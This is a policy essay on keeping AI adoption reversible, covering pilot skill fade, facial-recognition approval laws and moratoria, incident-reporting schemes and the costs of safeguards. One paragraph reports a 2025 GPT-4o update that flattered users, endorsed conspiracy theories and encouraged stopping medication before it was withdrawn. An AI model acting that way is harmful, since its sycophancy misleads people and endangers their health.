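Autopilots do most of the flying, so airlines have dealt for decades with the risk that pilots lose their manual flying skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no adequate way of checking whether pilots were keeping up those skills, which made the recommendation a weak protection.

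Practice also has to cover the right skills. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. Doctors who use AI to spot growths during a colonoscopy may get worse at finding them unaided, so they too would need to practise looking for growths as well as handling the instrument.

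A benefits office could have caseworkers decide a random 5% of claims without the software. If it handles 50,000 claims a year and each takes an hour, that is 2,500 hours, or fewer than two full-time jobs. The office could also use these claims to check whether the software makes more mistakes than people do. Claimants in the sample might wait longer for their money, so the office should put them at the front of the queue.

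### Approval before use

Elected councils can refuse a system before anyone depends on it. In 2019 San Francisco barred its departments from using facial recognition and required them to get the elected board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. The law protects people who would never have found out about a tool, but it applies only to the city, so a shop can still install these systems. In March 2024 the city's voters loosened the law to let police use a new tool for up to a year before seeking approval. They were entitled to do that, but officers may come to rely on the tool within that year, and the board would then find it much harder to refuse.

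New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, mainly to let police identify suspects in violent crimes. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later incident database entry, which says the city's police used banned facial-recognition software. The Washington Post had revealed in 2025 that a private camera network was sending officers automatic alerts when it recognised a wanted person, so police could benefit from the software without running it themselves. Police can easily evade an approval law in this way unless it also covers information they receive from others.

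A moratorium, or temporary ban, can be worthwhile if lawmakers use the time to set rules. In July 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorised it. A year later the state allowed it again with conditions, including at least 98% accuracy in federal tests. Lawmakers used the pause to agree on a standard, although officers can still trust a wrong match from software that meets it.

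California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years, but the public lost that protection on 1 January 2023 because the legislature didn't renew the ban. In France, inaction instead ended the authorities' permission to use AI. Lawmakers who want to keep removal possible should therefore put the expiry date on the permission to use a system and keep the safeguard in force until it is repealed.

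### Reports from people affected

Collingridge's criteria also require people to discover mistakes quickly, and those affected often notice first. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and was entertaining to post about. A fault that harms a small group and is less entertaining to post about could go unnoticed.

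One proposal is a permanent scheme in which people report problems with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. American health agencies already do this for vaccines. If reports of a side effect become unusually common, as happened with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, the agencies investigate and warn people. A hospital could do the same for software that transcribes appointments. It might find that the software often makes mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, and then warn its doctors.

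As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI. It would be fairly cheap, but it would miss people who don't know that a system affected them. Reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many affected people didn't report it. A company that collects reports about its own product can fix problems quickly, but it can also quietly ignore the reports. If a regulator ran the scheme instead, it could publish the reports but might lack the power to make the company act.

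### What a way back costs

Businesses object that rules like these delay useful systems and raise prices for people who want them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) makes this case for the US Chamber of Commerce. He argues that parts of Colorado's draft are "operationally infeasible", counts human review among the duties with the highest impact, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He also complains that the state has not published an estimate of the cost of complying. This is a fair complaint, since it is hard to judge whether the protection is worth the cost without one. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked Colorado for stronger rules.

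Safeguards don't always slow adoption, however. The city in the earlier example should wait a year before adopting the AI system if undoing the decision would be expensive, and adopt at once if it would be cheap. If exit terms and keeping staff in practice reduce the cost of undoing it from £40 million to £5 million, adopting at once is worth £8 million more than waiting, so the city should go ahead as long as those safeguards cost less than £8 million.

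Some safeguards raise prices. Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers spends £300,000 a year on people who can review its software's decisions. Each customer pays £3 a year, including those who never appeal. Even they benefit, because the software could wrongly refuse any of them. The same expense isn't justified for a button that translates web pages, because users can ignore a bad translation. Leaving out a safeguard can also raise prices. Australian subscribers who didn't want Copilot paid up to A$50 a year more when Microsoft didn't tell them about the cheaper plan.

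The objection is strongest against outright bans on systems that may save lives. In the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI found about one more cancer per 1,000 women screened. A region that screens 20,000 women a year and refuses the software would find about 20 fewer cancers each year, though some of those might never have caused illness. A trial with a stopping rule would let many of the women benefit while the region checked for harm.

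Institutions also don't need every safeguard at the start. A company can add an off switch in its next update, and a hospital can set up a reporting scheme in a few months. But a benefits office that lets its last experienced caseworkers go may need years to train new ones, so it should keep some even while the software seems to be working well.
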